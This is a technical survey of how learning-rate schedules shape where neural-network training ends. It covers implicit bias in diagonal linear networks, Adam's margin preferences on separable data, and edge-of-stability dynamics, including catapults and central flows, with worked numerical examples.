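### Two schedules, two exact fits

In real training, the gradients depend on the earlier steps. The example with features (1, 2) is small enough to run in full. The table shows where training from α = 0.1 ends under several schedules.

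| Schedule | β₁ | β₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow | 0.069 | 0.965 |
| 0.1 throughout | 0.083 | 0.958 |
| 0.1 for ten steps, then 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.958 |
| 0.2 throughout | 0.097 | 0.952 |
| 0.2 for five steps, then 0.1 | 0.097 | 0.952 |

The solution in every row fits the training example perfectly, and no loss barrier separates the solutions. Both learning rates are below the stability limit at all of them, where the sharpness is about 7.8. The solutions differ only because of what the steps accumulated during training, and the difference persists because the solutions form a continuous line. The later learning rate has no visible effect because, by the switch, the loss has already fallen below 0.5% of its starting value and little gradient is left to accumulate. If the true rule is (0, 1), the run that starts with large steps does worse.

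### The scale and shape of the gain

Even and colleagues call the sum Σ q(ηₖ∇L(βₖ)) the gain. It has one entry for each coefficient, and both its overall size (its scale) and its distribution across the coefficients (its shape) matter. When α is small, the function that training minimises is close to

Σᵢ ( ln(1/α) + ½ Gainᵢ ) |βᵢ|

which is a weighted ℓ1 norm. An equal gain on every coefficient has the same effect as a smaller α, and so favours the sparse solution. An unequal gain makes some coefficients more expensive than others. If the expensive ones are those that the sparse solution uses, training ends further from it.

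In the example with features (1, 2), and without the perturbation term, the formula gives (0.04, 0.98) if the gain cuts α² from 0.01 to 0.0034 for both coefficients. This is sparser than the gradient-flow solution. If the gain makes the same cut only for β₂, the formula gives (0.12, 0.94), which is less sparse than the gradient-flow solution. Full-batch gradient descent is closer to the unequal case because the gradient for β₂ is always twice the gradient for β₁. With a learning rate of 0.2, the gains are 0.66 for β₁ and 3.6 for β₂.

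Within the range of learning rates for which they prove convergence, Even and colleagues show that the scale of the gain is proportional to the learning rate. Each term contains the squared learning rate, but training with a smaller learning rate takes more steps, which adds more terms. Near the largest learning rate at which training still converges, the loss bounces for a long time before it settles, and the gain can grow without bound. For normally distributed inputs, the scale depends on the learning rate divided by the batch size. This matches the common rule of thumb for large-batch training of raising the learning rate and batch size together.

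The batch size also changes the shape of the gain. Suppose the inputs are independent standard normal variables and the true rule has three coefficients equal to 1 and the rest 0. With plenty of data, the full-batch gradient at the start is close to minus the true coefficients, so its square is about 1 for the three useful features and about 0 for the others. The gain falls almost entirely on the coefficients that training should recover. With one example per batch, the gradient is the example's feature vector times its error, so it spreads over every feature. Its expected square is 5 for the useful features and 3 for the others, which makes the gain much more even. Even and colleagues could not analyse the shape over a whole run, but they observed that the first few steps largely determine it.

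### Large steps help SGD and hinder full-batch descent

Their main experiment has 20 training examples, 30 features, a true rule with 3 nonzero coefficients and no noise, and a starting scale of α = 0.1. They train with a range of constant learning rates and measure the test loss after convergence. At small learning rates, SGD and full-batch gradient descent both match gradient flow. As the learning rate grows, SGD's test loss falls and gradient descent's rises, although all the runs fit the training data. The scale of the gain rises steeply for both methods near their largest workable learning rates, so only the gain's shape can explain the opposite results.

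To check the shape of the gain across coefficients, Even and colleagues fixed a true rule with 4 nonzero coefficients out of 100, trained on 50 examples, and repeated this with 100 random sets of inputs. The gain of SGD was about the same for all coefficients, while the gain of gradient descent was far higher for the four nonzero ones. In another run, with 2 nonzero coefficients out of 100, gradient descent used a learning rate too large for the sparse solution to be stable. Those two coefficients oscillated and drifted towards zero until training settled at a different solution, with a sharpness just below the stability limit.

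The flatness of the final minimum does not explain which method does better. Larger steps led gradient descent to minima with lower sharpness, yet its test loss rose. In SGD, larger steps lowered the trace of the Hessian, the sum of the curvatures in all directions. To explain the difference, Even and colleagues give a rough argument that, in these networks, low sharpness goes with a small maximum coefficient, which spreads the fit over many features, while a low trace goes with a small ℓ1 norm.

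Whether large steps harm gradient descent also depends on the data. When Even and colleagues repeated the main experiment with inputs centred on 5 instead of 0, gradient descent behaved like SGD, and large steps helped both. The shared offset makes the full-batch gradient similar for every feature, so the gain is uniform across features. If the offset affects only the features that the sparse rule uses, large steps hinder recovery again.

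### When the perturbation term matters

Even and colleagues prove that the entries of β̃₀ are at most α² for sufficiently small learning rates, and they drop the term because the coefficients of any exact fit are much larger. But the term's effect on which solution training reaches depends on its size relative to α∞², which is also tiny. In the example with features (1, 2), the gain alone predicts a β₁ of 0.092 at a learning rate of 0.1, while training reaches 0.083. At a learning rate of 0.2, it predicts 0.21, while training reaches 0.097.

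Sanyal, Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *Mind the Drift*, rewrite the theorem to make this effect visible. The final solution minimises ψ plus a linear term, ½ Σᵢ Driftᵢ βᵢ, where the drift adds up

d(z) = ln|(1 + z)/(1 − z)| − 2z ≈ ⅔z³, with z = ηg

The gain grows with the square of z and the drift with the cube, so only the drift depends on the sign of z. When a coefficient is growing towards a positive value, z is negative and the drift lowers the penalty on that coefficient, offsetting 13% of the gain at z = −0.2 and 58% at z = −0.8. When training oscillates, z alternates in sign, so the contributions to the drift cancel while the gain continues to build up.

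Sanyal and colleagues illustrate this with three coefficients that must satisfy √2β₁ + β₃ = 3.1 and √2β₂ + β₃ = 3.1. The sparse solution is (0, 0, 3.1), and a denser one is (2.19, 2.19, 0). A constant learning rate of 0.3 brought training closer to the sparse solution than 0.4 did, partly because of the stability limit. The sparse solution has a sharpness of at least 6.2, which is below the limit of 6.7 at 0.3 but above the limit of 5 at 0.4. At 0.4, training oscillated, and the drift no longer kept up with the gain.

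Sanyal and colleagues also changed the learning rate partway through training on a larger problem, with 48 examples, 768 features and 4 nonzero coefficients. The rate was 0.35 for the first 500 of 10,000 epochs and 0.05 after that. The drop helped the runs converge, but full-batch gradient descent still did not reach the sparse solution, although gradient flow from the same start comes much closer to it. SGD with batches of 12 did not reach it either, so the advantage that Even and colleagues derived for single-example batches may not carry over to larger batches. The formula reproduced the full-batch solution exactly when given the gain and drift accumulated during that run. With the drift set to zero, it gave a much denser solution.

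### What the formula can predict

For any schedule, the theorem describes where training ends if it converges. Even and colleagues prove convergence only when every learning rate is below c/(LB). Here L measures the curvature of the loss in β, B is an upper bound on the size of the coefficients during training, and c is 1/64 in their proof. This condition keeps every scaled gradient ηg between −½ and ½. The largest effects in their experiments occur at higher learning rates, where they observed convergence but did not prove it.

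The formula also needs the gradients from every step, so it can be used only after training. Even and colleagues respond to the objection that any end point minimises some function, such as the distance to itself, by pointing out that α∞ and β̃₀ depend on the learning rate and batch size in ways that can be analysed, as the argument about the shape of the gain shows. This analysis supports general statements about how two schedules compare, such as that large early steps produce most of the gain, but it can't predict either result exactly.

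García Malaxechebarría, Paquette and colleagues (2026), in *High-dimensional Limit of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks*, do obtain forecasts, but of the test loss and the average curvature. In their setting, each step draws a new example with independent, normally distributed features, and the number of features d grows without limit. They measure training time as the number of steps divided by d, and the learning rate can follow any bounded schedule in that time. They prove that both quantities then follow fixed curves, with random deviations that shrink as d grows. In a large enough network, two seeds with the same schedule therefore give almost the same loss curve, and solving a deterministic equation gives that curve without any training run. Unlike earlier approximations, the result does not require the learning rate to shrink to zero.

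In the previous section, the schedule dropped out of gradient flow. Their approximation shows how random batches change this. If time is again measured as the accumulated learning rate, the average motion doesn't depend on the schedule, but the noise strength is proportional to the square root of the current learning rate. The schedule therefore determines how noisy each part of the path is. In simulations with larger learning rates, the test loss sometimes rose sharply while the curvature fell.

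These results do not show which exact fit a schedule leads to, because with an endless supply of new examples and some variation in every feature, only the true coefficients bring the loss to zero. García Malaxechebarría and colleagues leave implicit bias to later work. Their proof that the loss falls exponentially to zero covers only a special case with a small constant learning rate.

Diagonal linear networks are much simpler than ordinary networks. They are linear in their inputs and give each coefficient its own pair of weights, so they have no shared neurons and learn no new features. Sanyal and colleagues tried to extend the idea to an image classifier, DeiT-Small, by tracking a gain and a drift for parts of its attention layers during 300 epochs of training. The drift levelled off while the gain continued to grow, as in the small model, but they call the result only suggestive, partly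 because the theory assumes an optimiser that updates each coordinate separately and theirs does not. The formula of Even and colleagues also requires a single learning rate for all the weights at each step, so it covers schedules that adapt that rate during training, but not Adam.

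## Adam in classification: the decay rate of the schedule changes which solution is preferred

The formula for diagonal linear networks does not cover Adam, one of the most widely used training methods. Gronich and Vardi (2026) prove in *Watch Your Step* that when Adam trains a network to separate two classes, the schedule's decay rate changes the kind of solution the weights approach.

### Adam's update

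Adam keeps two running averages for each weight. At step n, with gradient g, it updates them by

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

The first average smooths the gradient, and the second tracks its squared size. Both start at zero and are therefore too small at first, so Adam divides them by 1 − β₁ⁿ and 1 − β₂ⁿ to get m̂ and v̂. It then changes the weight by

w ← w − ηₙ m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

The usual settings are β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, so m averages over roughly the last 10 gradients and v over roughly the last 1,000. The stability constant ε, usually 10⁻⁸, prevents division by zero.

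At Adam's first step, m̂ equals the gradient g and √v̂ equals |g|, so every weight moves by the learning rate η whether its gradient is 100 or 0.001. The same holds later if the gradient changes little over 1,000 steps. Adam then behaves like sign gradient descent, which uses only the sign of each weight's gradient. If the gradient shrinks quickly, √v̂ still reflects the larger gradients of earlier steps, so the weight moves by less than η.

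The schedule still affects Adam when time is measured as accumulated learning rate, because Adam's running averages decay at a fixed rate per step. A larger learning rate moves the weights further in the same 1,000 steps, so v, the running average of squared gradients, includes gradients from points farther apart in weight space.

### A loss with no finite minimum

Let each training example have a label y of +1 or −1, and let the sign of the network's output f(x; w) be its prediction. The exponential loss is the sum of exp(−y f(x; w)) over the examples, and the logistic loss behaves the same way once the outputs are large. The data are separable if some setting of the weights w classifies every example correctly. In that case no finite weights minimize the loss, so training pushes the weights towards infinity. For example, a linear classifier with output w₁ + 2w₂ on its only example, x =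 (1, 2) with label +1, has a loss of 0.05 at w = (1, 1) and about 10⁻¹³ at (10, 10), but the loss never reaches zero.

The direction of the weights can still converge, and in many networks the direction alone determines the predictions. A network is homogeneous of degree L if multiplying all its weights by a positive number z multiplies its output by z^L. A network with L layers, ReLU activations (which replace negative values by zero) and no bias terms is homogeneous of degree L. Doubling every weight of such a network with three layers makes its output eight times as large but changes no prediction. Here, two schedules reach different solutions if their weights grow in different directions.

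The margin compares such directions:

γ(w) = minᵢ yᵢ f(xᵢ; w/‖w‖)

The margin is the output on the least confidently classified example after the weights have been scaled to size 1, so it depends on how size is measured. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value of any weight. In the example with x = (1, 2), the direction (1, 2) has the largest ℓ2 margin, 2.24, and (1, 1) has the largest ℓ∞ margin, 3. These two classifiers put the new input (3, −2) in different classes, with outputs of −1 and +1.

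Gradient descent ends at the first of these classifiers, since every gradient is a multiple of (1, 2). Sign gradient descent moves both weights equally and ends at the second. The general result for gradient descent on linear classifiers goes back to Soudry and colleagues in 2018, and *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (Baek, Song and Yun, 2025) starts from it. For networks with several layers, the margin can have many local optima. Theorems for these networks guarantee only that the limiting direction meets the first-order (KKT) conditions for a largest margin, which local optima also meet.

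### What strongly decaying schedules do

Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data*, proved that Adam without ε converges to the largest ℓ∞ margin on linear classifiers when the learning rate decays to zero but has an infinite sum. Within that family, the schedule affects only how fast the margin converges. For a rate proportional to t^(−a), their bound on the gap to the largest margin shrinks fastest near a = 2/3, roughly as t^(−1/3), and only as 1/log t at a = 1. Fan et al. (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Spectral Descent and Muon on Multiclass Separable Data*, extended the ℓ∞ result to multiclass linear classifiers.

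In *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, Gronich and Vardi (2026) needed a much faster decay for networks with several layers. The learning rate has to fall faster than t^(1/L − 1), or t^(−2/3) for L = 3. They also assumed smooth activation functions and weights whose direction converges. They checked the result by training two-layer networks to tell even from odd handwritten digits, with a learning rate proportional to t^(−0.8). Adam and sign gradient descent with momentum achieved the largest ℓ∞ margins, and normalised gradient descent achieved the largest ℓ2 margin.

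### Three ranges of schedules

*Watch Your Step* also covers slower decays, in which the learning rate is proportional to t^α with α above −1. The outcome then depends on two thresholds.

- If α < 1/L − 1, the limit meets the conditions for the largest ℓ∞ margin, as in the earlier work.
- If 1/L − 1 ≤ α ≤ 1/L − 1/2, the same holds, provided that the direction of the gradient converges to a vector with no zero entries. Whether it holds without this condition is an open question.
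- If α > 1/L − 1/2, the limit depends on the run's own history, and for linear networks Gronich and Vardi rule out any single margin that all runs maximise.

For L = 3 the thresholds are −2/3 and −1/6.

| α | Learning rate at step 1,000, relative to step 1 | Position for L = 3 | Margin that the limit maximises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | above −1/6 | one weighted by the run's history |
| −1/2 | 3.2% | between −2/3 and −1/6 | ℓ∞, if the gradient condition holds |
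| −0.8 | 0.4% | below −2/3 | ℓ∞ |

The thresholds depend on the network's depth. For a linear classifier (L = 1) they are 0 and 1/2, so every schedule that decays as a power of t falls in the lowest range, and the result of Zhang and colleagues applies. With three or more layers, even a constant learning rate is above the upper threshold. Inverse-square-root decay is in the middle range for any network with two or more layers.

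The condition for the middle range is hard to satisfy. If it holds, all the weights end up with the same absolute value relative to the largest.

### How the denominator freezes

Each Adam step is at most a constant multiple of η. After t steps, the weights are therefore at most of order t^(α+1), and the network's output is at most of order t^(L(α+1)). The loss is roughly exp(−smallest output), so α and L limit how fast it can fall.

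When α < 1/L − 1, the exponent L(α+1) is below 1 and the loss falls more slowly than any exponential. Late in training the gradient barely changes over 1,000 steps, so √v̂ stays close to its magnitude. Each weight with a sizeable gradient then moves by about η per step, as in sign gradient descent, which leads to the ℓ∞ margin.

When α is larger, full-size steps would make the loss fall faster than exponentially. But v can shrink by at most a factor of β₂ per step, so √v, the denominator of Adam's update, can shrink by at most √β₂, which is about 0.9995 at the usual setting. If the gradients shrink faster than that, the steps get smaller. This keeps the loss decaying by a factor of about √β₂ per step, or tenfold every 4,600 steps. To leading order, this rate doesn't depend on the base learning rate or α.

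With the loss falling exponentially, the outputs grow in proportion to t. The weights then grow as t^(1/L), and each step is of order t^(1/L − 1). The schedule alone would give steps of order t^α, so the ratio m̂/√v̂ has to shrink as t^(−ζ), where

ζ = α − (1/L − 1)

The history enters through v. Writing out the running average gives

vₙ = β₂ⁿ Sₙ, with Sₙ = (1 − β₂) Σₛ gₛ² / β₂ˢ

where the sum runs over all steps s up to n. The factor β₂ⁿ is the same for every weight, so only S differs between weights. S can only grow, and its relative increase at step n is at most of order n^(−2ζ). These increases have a finite sum if 2ζ > 1, which is the same as α > 1/L − 1/2. In that case S settles at a finite value ω for each weight, and early gradients make a lasting contribution to it. If 2ζ ≤ 1, S grows without limit for the weights with sizeable gradients, and the late gradients swamp the early ones.

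Once S has settled, Adam acts like gradient descent with momentum in which weight j has the fixed multiplier 1/√ωⱼ. Gronich and Vardi prove that the limiting direction then meets the first-order conditions for minimising

½ Σⱼ √ωⱼ wⱼ²

subject to yᵢ f(xᵢ; w) ≥ 1 for every example. This is a weighted ℓ2 margin. A weight that had large gradients early on is expensive to increase, much as a large gain made a coefficient expensive in the diagonal linear networks. Like the gain, ω comes out of the run itself and is not known beforehand.

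### One data set, many directions

The proof that no single margin fits all runs uses a network of width one, f = b(u₁x₁ + u₂x₂), and two examples with label +1. The accompanying experiment uses the examples (2, 1) and (35, 0). Only the first example contributes to the gradient for u₂, while both contribute to the gradient for u₁. If the initial outputs on the two examples are equal, the gradient for u₁ is at first 37 times that for u₂. If the initial output on the second example is much larger, the ratio is at first close to 2. Late in training, the output on (35, 0) is so large that this example contributes almost nothing to the gradient, and the ratio is close to 2 in every run.

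The frozen denominators can preserve the early difference. If √ω is r times as large for u₁ as for u₂, the weighted margin leads to u₁/u₂ = 2/r. Here r lies between 2 and 37, so u₁ may end up equal to u₂ or as small as about a twentieth of it. The first solution classifies the input (1, −0.5) as positive and the second classifies it as negative. Since different starts on the same data lead to a continuous range of limits, any function that all the limits minimise would have to be constant. For wider linear networks, Gronich and Vardi prove this only for convex functions, which include every squared norm.

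They ran this network from 142 starting points for 600,000 updates each, and the runs ended in directions spread widely over the attainable range. Over the last 100,000 updates no run's direction varied by more than 0.012. They had picked the starting points for wide coverage, so the spread shows what can happen but not how much ordinary random starts would differ. Since L = 2 puts the upper threshold at 0, they also had to use a learning rate that grew, as t^0.15. The experiment varied the initial weights and not the early learning rate. But S records whatever gradients a run meets, so a warmup could plausibly change the outcome in the same way. (Adam's tendency to forget the scale of its initial weights is a separate, finite-time effect.)

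### Margins on handwritten digits

A second set of experiments comes close to comparing two schedules from one start. Gronich and Vardi trained three-layer ReLU networks on 1,024 handwritten digits, again to tell even from odd. The learning rate at step k was 0.0003·k^α, with α set to 0, −0.1, −0.3, −0.5 or −0.7. For each of five seeds, all five schedules started from the same weights. Every step used all the images, so the order of the data had no effect.

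In the first version, the initial weights were very small, ε was zero and training continued until the loss reached 10⁻²⁰. The loss fell at the predicted pace for every α ≥ −0.5, and much more slowly for α = −0.7. The ℓ∞ margin was largest for α = −0.7 and was small and falling for α = 0 and −0.1. The two middle schedules gave margins in between. At α = −0.3, the margin rose throughout for some seeds, dipped and recovered for others, and for the rest peaked, then fell and did not recover by the end of the run. The ℓ∞ preference may appear only later in training, but these runs do not confirm it.

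The test of the weighted margin used ω from the end of one run to score all five seeds. The run that supplied ω scored highest with a constant learning rate but not with α = −0.7, as the theory predicts. All these measurements are of margins, not accuracy on new images, so they do not show which schedule gives the better classifier.

### The stability constant, small batches and finite runs

The theory sets ε to zero. If ε is positive and training continues indefinitely, the gradients eventually become so small that ε dominates the denominator, and Adam turns into ordinary gradient descent with momentum. Gronich and Vardi therefore repeated the digit experiment with standard initial weights, using ε = 0 and ε = 10⁻⁸ in separate runs and stopping at a loss of 10⁻¹⁰ or after a million steps. The two values of ε gave similar margins for most of training. Late in the runs with ε = 10⁻⁸, the ℓ∞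 margin fell for the two fastest-decaying schedules and the ℓ2 margin rose, but the schedules stayed in the same order by ℓ∞ margin to the end.

The restriction to full batches is more serious, because small batches can remove the ℓ∞ preference even under strong decay. Baek and colleagues trained linear classifiers with Adam on one example at a time, so v averaged the squared gradients of single examples, which can differ greatly from the square of the average gradient. They built data sets in which all the features of an example have the same absolute value, such as (2, 2, 2, −2). The denominators are then nearly equal across the weights, and Adam converges to the largest ℓ2 margin instead, for learning rates proportional to t^(−a) with a between 2/3 and 1. On random data, Adam went in a third direction, closer to the ℓ2 solution than to the ℓ∞ one. No comparable theorem covers the effect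 of small batches on the frozen denominators.

The proofs also treat training as a continuous process that continues forever, although the experiments used discrete steps. For three layers and a constant learning rate, the proved bound on the distance between S and its final value shrinks only as t^(−1/3), so reducing the bound tenfold takes a thousand times as many steps. The theory does not cover cosine decay, which reaches zero after a set number of steps.

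## Gradient descent at the edge of stability: the step size limits where training can settle

In diagonal linear networks and in classifiers trained with Adam, the learning rate influenced which of many reachable solutions training ended at. A learning rate can also rule out some solutions. If the sharpness at a minimum exceeds the stability limit, 2/η, where η is the learning rate, gradient descent cannot settle there even when it comes very close.

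### Two learning rates on one curve of minima

The two-weight network from the first section is enough to show this. Call its weights u and v, so that the loss is

L = ½(uv − 1)²

The minima form the curve uv = 1, and the sharpness at each of them is u² + v². Writing e for the error uv − 1, one step of gradient descent is

u ← u − ηev

v ← v − ηeu

The table follows two runs from (3, 0.1), one at η = 0.1 and the other at η = 0.3.

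| Step | η = 0.1: (u, v) | Loss | η = 0.3: (u, v) | Loss | u² + v² at η = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3.000, 0.100) | 0.245 | (3.000, 0.100) | 0.245 | 9.01 |
| 1 | (3.007, 0.310) | 0.002 | (3.021, 0.730) | 0.726 | 9.66 |
| 2 | (3.009, 0.330) | 0.000 | (2.757, −0.362) | 1.998 | 7.73 |
| 3 | (3.009, 0.332) | 0.000 | (2.540, 1.291) | 2.597 | 8.12 |
| 4 | (3.009, 0.332) | 0.000 | (1.657, −0.445) | 1.510 | 2.94 |
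| 5 | (3.009, 0.332) | 0.000 | (1.425, 0.419) | 0.081 | 2.21 |
| 6 | (3.009, 0.332) | 0.000 | (1.475, 0.591) | 0.008 | 2.53 |
| Limit | (3.009, 0.332) | 0 | (1.505, 0.664) | 0 | 2.71 |

At η = 0.1 the stability limit is 20. The run goes almost straight to the nearest part of the curve and settles where the sharpness is 9.2. At η = 0.3 the limit is 6.7, so the same minimum is unstable. Near it, each step multiplies the error by 1 − 0.3 × 9.2, or about −1.75. The run jumps back and forth across the curve while the loss climbs to more than ten times its starting value. The jumps shrink u, and by step 4 the run reaches a flatter region, where it converges.

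The stability limit explains why the second run could not stay at a sharpness of 9.2, but not why it ended at 2.7 instead of just under 6.7. That depends on the size of the jumps. The identity from the diagonal linear networks holds here too:

new (u² − v²) = (1 − (ηe)²) · (u² − v²)

Over the whole run at η = 0.3, these factors multiply to 0.203 and reduce u² − v² from 8.99 to 1.82. The only minimum with positive weights and that difference has a sharpness of 2.7. At η = 0.1, the factors multiply to 0.995, so the run ends almost exactly where gradient flow would.

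The order of the two rates also matters. A run that takes five steps at 0.3 and then continues at 0.1 stays in the flat region and ends at a sharpness of 2.7. If the first five steps are at 0.1 instead, the run is very close to the sharp minimum when the rate rises to 0.3. The remaining error then grows by a factor of 1.75 per step, and about 20 steps later the run moves to a flatter minimum. Raising the learning rate can make a stable minimum unstable, while lowering it does not. The next section describes the same effect in fine-tuning image classifiers.

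The two end points compute the same function, so neither is worse than the other, and the loss on the straight line between them never exceeds 0.008.

### The catapult

Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, studied this kind of escape in wider networks and called it the catapult effect. Their simplest model has n hidden neurons and no activation function. It has one training example, with input 1 and target 0, and its output is f = (u·v)/√n, where u and v are now lists of n weights. The curvature measure is λ = (‖u‖² + ‖v‖²)/n, which is close to the sharpness in wide networks. One step of gradient descent changes the two quantities exactly as follows:

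fₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηλₜ + η²fₜ²/n) fₜ

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + (ηfₜ²/n)(ηλₜ − 4)

With λ₀ for the curvature at the start, three ranges of learning rate follow for large n.

- Below 2/λ₀, the output shrinks at every step and the curvature barely changes. Lewkowycz and colleagues call this the lazy phase.
- Between 2/λ₀ and 4/λ₀, the output at first grows. Once f² is comparable to n, the second equation cuts the curvature sharply, because ηλ − 4 is negative. When λ has fallen below 2/η, the output shrinks again and training converges.
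- Above 4/λ₀, the curvature grows along with the output, and training diverges.

With n = 1,000, λ₀ = 2, f₀ = 1 and η = 1.5, which lies in the middle range, the output changes sign and nearly doubles at each of the first few steps, reaching a size of 19 after five. By then the curvature has fallen only to 1.5. Two steps later it is 0.2, far below the stability limit 2/η ≈ 1.33, and the output is already shrinking. The growth phase lasts about log n steps, so it is short even in very wide networks.

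Lewkowycz and colleagues then checked these ranges in real networks trained with SGD on a squared-error loss. They used a fully connected network on handwritten digits and a Wide ResNet, an image classifier. At learning rates below 2/λ₀, the curvature stayed nearly constant early in training. Above that value, the curvature fell, and the loss rose and came down again within ten steps. The upper boundary did not match the model, since ReLU networks trained at rates up to about 12/λ₀, a figure they found by experiment and had no derivation for.

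### Sharpness rises to the limit

A catapult happens when the learning rate is too large for the initial curvature. Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that full-batch gradient descent reaches the stability limit even when it starts well below it. A neural network's sharpness tends to rise while training is stable, which they call progressive sharpening. In one VGG image classifier, sharpness under gradient flow rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,228.

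Their main example is a small network with two hidden layers, trained on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. At η = 0.01, its sharpness climbed to the limit of 200. The weights then began to oscillate along the direction of greatest curvature, and after about 215 more steps the loss spiked, but training did not diverge. The sharpness stayed at or just above 200, and the loss went up and down from step to step but fell over longer stretches. Cohen and colleagues call this regime the edge of stability. With momentum, the sharpness also rose to a limit and levelled off there, but the limit is above 2/η for Polyak momentum and below it for Nesterov momentum.

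To test whether the learning rate was holding the sharpness down, they trained at η = 2/200 until step 6,000 and then cut the rate to 2/300. The sharpness began to rise at once and levelled off again at the new limit of 300. A decaying schedule therefore lets training enter regions that the earlier, larger rate had excluded. A small enough rate keeps the sharpness from ever reaching its limit, but it makes training much slower. In one comparison, training took 3,700 steps at such a rate and 1,000 at a larger one.

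No one has yet explained why sharpness rises. It rises less in wider or shallower networks and on easier tasks. With cross-entropy loss, it usually drops near the end of training, because the loss function flattens once the network's predicted probabilities are close to 0 or 1.

### The break-even point

Jastrzębski, Szymczak and colleagues (2020), in *The Break-Even Point on Optimization Trajectories of Deep Neural Networks*, had proposed a similar picture for SGD a year earlier. They assumed that curvature grows early in training until SGD becomes unstable along the sharpest direction. For curvature λ in that direction, a training set of N examples and batches of b examples, the condition for stability is

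(1 − ηλ)² + s²η²(N − b) / (b(N − 1)) ≤ 1

where s² is the variance of the curvature between individual examples. With the full batch, the second term vanishes and λ = 2/η is the limit. Smaller batches increase the second term, so training becomes unstable at a lower curvature. The break-even point is the first moment at which the two sides are equal. In their model, curvature never again exceeds its value at that point.

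The experiments agreed with the main prediction. For a simple convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the highest sharpness during training was 26 at η = 0.1 and 211 at η = 0.01, close to the full-batch limits of 20 and 200. The gradients of individual examples also varied less at the larger rate. Curvature peaked early, near 60% training accuracy. The learning rate had similar effects on gradient noise in an ImageNet classifier and in the language model BERT during fine-tuning.

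Jastrzębski and colleagues concluded that the early learning rate shapes the rest of training. But most of their runs used the same rate early and late, so comparing them cannot separate the effects of the early and late rates. When Cohen and colleagues cut the learning rate during training, their results suggested that, with full batches, the current rate controls sharpness and the early rate has little lasting effect on it. Different early rates can still lead to different weights, because many points have the same sharpness.

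### The central flow

A quadratic loss predicts divergence at the edge of stability, so something that a quadratic leaves out must pull the sharpness back. Damian and colleagues identified it in 2023 by expanding the loss one order further. Suppose the weights have swung a distance x from their average position w̄ along the sharpest direction q. The gradient there is approximately

∇L(w̄) + x S(w̄) q + ½x² ∇S(w̄)

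where S is the sharpness. The second term produces the swinging. The third is a multiple of the gradient of the sharpness itself, so a step against it moves the weights towards flatter ground. As x grows, this force grows with its square until the sharpness drops below 2/η and the swings die down.

Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, average this gradient over the swings. The average of x is zero, so the second term disappears, but x² has a positive average σ². The average path then follows a smooth curve that they call the central flow:

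dw/dt = −η [ ∇L(w) + ½σ²(t) ∇S(w) ]

To find σ², they use the observation that sharpness stops rising at the limit. Only one value holds it exactly constant:

σ²(t) = 2 ⟨∇S(w), −∇L(w)⟩ / ‖∇S(w)‖²

The numerator measures how fast ordinary training would increase the sharpness. With this σ², the central flow is gradient flow without the part of each movement that raises the sharpness. When the sharpness is below the limit, σ² is zero and the central flow is ordinary gradient flow. When several curvatures reach the limit together, a matrix replaces σ².

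A two-variable loss from Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, makes the balance visible:

f(x, y) = ½(y + x)x² − ε(x + y)

For small ε, this loss has a valley close to x = 0 whose sharpness is about y. The last term pushes y up, so the valley narrows during training. Each step changes y by η(ε − ½x²). Once y reaches 2/η, the swings in x grow until x² averages 2ε, and y stops rising. With ε = 0.01, a typical swing is about 0.14.

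Berthier derives the central flow as the limit of gradient descent when ε goes to zero. The swings are the fastest motion, their size rises and falls over about 1/√ε steps, and the drift along the valley takes about 1/ε steps. The derivation is formal and does not prove convergence. It also assumes that the path respects the stability limit, and Berthier notes that this assumption can fail for artificial losses. For example, with the simpler loss ½yx² − εy, a run that starts at exactly x = 0 never swings, and y grows past the stability limit without bound.

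#### Tests against gradient descent

Cohen, Damian and colleagues tested the central flow by solving its equation numerically and comparing the resulting path with the weights of gradient descent. In one test, they trained a vision transformer on part of CIFAR-10 at η = 0.01. The largest curvature of the loss reached 200 at about step 2,900, and the second largest did so at about step 3,600. The central flow stayed close to the weights throughout, while gradient flow drifted steadily away after about step 2,900. The central flow also predicted the size of the swings in each direction, although the swings looked erratic. They found similar agreement with other architectures and at several learning rates.

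The approximation gets worse as the learning rate grows. Errors can also build up from higher-order terms and from large spikes in the loss, which are more common with cross-entropy than with squared error. The approximation assumes that training starts out stable, so it does not describe the catapult in the two-weight example.

In the flow, the learning rate has two separate effects. It sets the speed along the path, which is all that a schedule controls in gradient flow, and it sets the boundary S = 2/η, which changes the path. The analysis keeps η fixed, but in the rate-cut experiment the boundary moves when η changes. Once training reaches the edge, a schedule therefore affects the path as well as the speed.

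The flow also explains part of the sudden fall in loss that often follows a learning-rate cut. At the edge, the average training loss of gradient descent exceeds the loss on the central flow by σ²/η, because the weights swing between the walls of a valley instead of following its floor. Smaller steps let the swings die down, and the loss falls towards its value on the floor. This drop requires no progress along the valley, so the loss just after a cut can overstate how much the network learned from the cut.

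### Adaptive methods and rival models

In the same paper, Cohen, Damian and colleagues derived central flows for RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum. The simplest version uses one adaptive step size for all the weights, the base learning rate η divided by the recent gradient size. At the edge, the swings make the gradient larger, which lowers the step size until it averages 2/S(w), the largest stable value at the current point. The base rate no longer sets the step size directly and only affects how strongly training is pushed towards flatter regions.

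A larger base rate can therefore slow training at first and speed it up later, once the weights reach regions where 2/S(w) is larger. When Cohen, Damian and colleagues removed the push toward lower curvature but kept the step-size rule, the resulting flow was slower in the long run. So two schedules can give an adaptive method nearly the same loss for a while but lead it into regions that allow very different step sizes.

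*Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (Regis and Chewi, 2026) extends central flows to momentum, Adam and AdamW (Adam with separate weight decay). For Adam, the quantity that settles is the preconditioned sharpness, which is the greatest curvature after rescaling each weight as Adam does. In a test with AdamW on a small fully connected network, the flow levelled off at the right value and tracked the actual weights better than a flow without oscillations.

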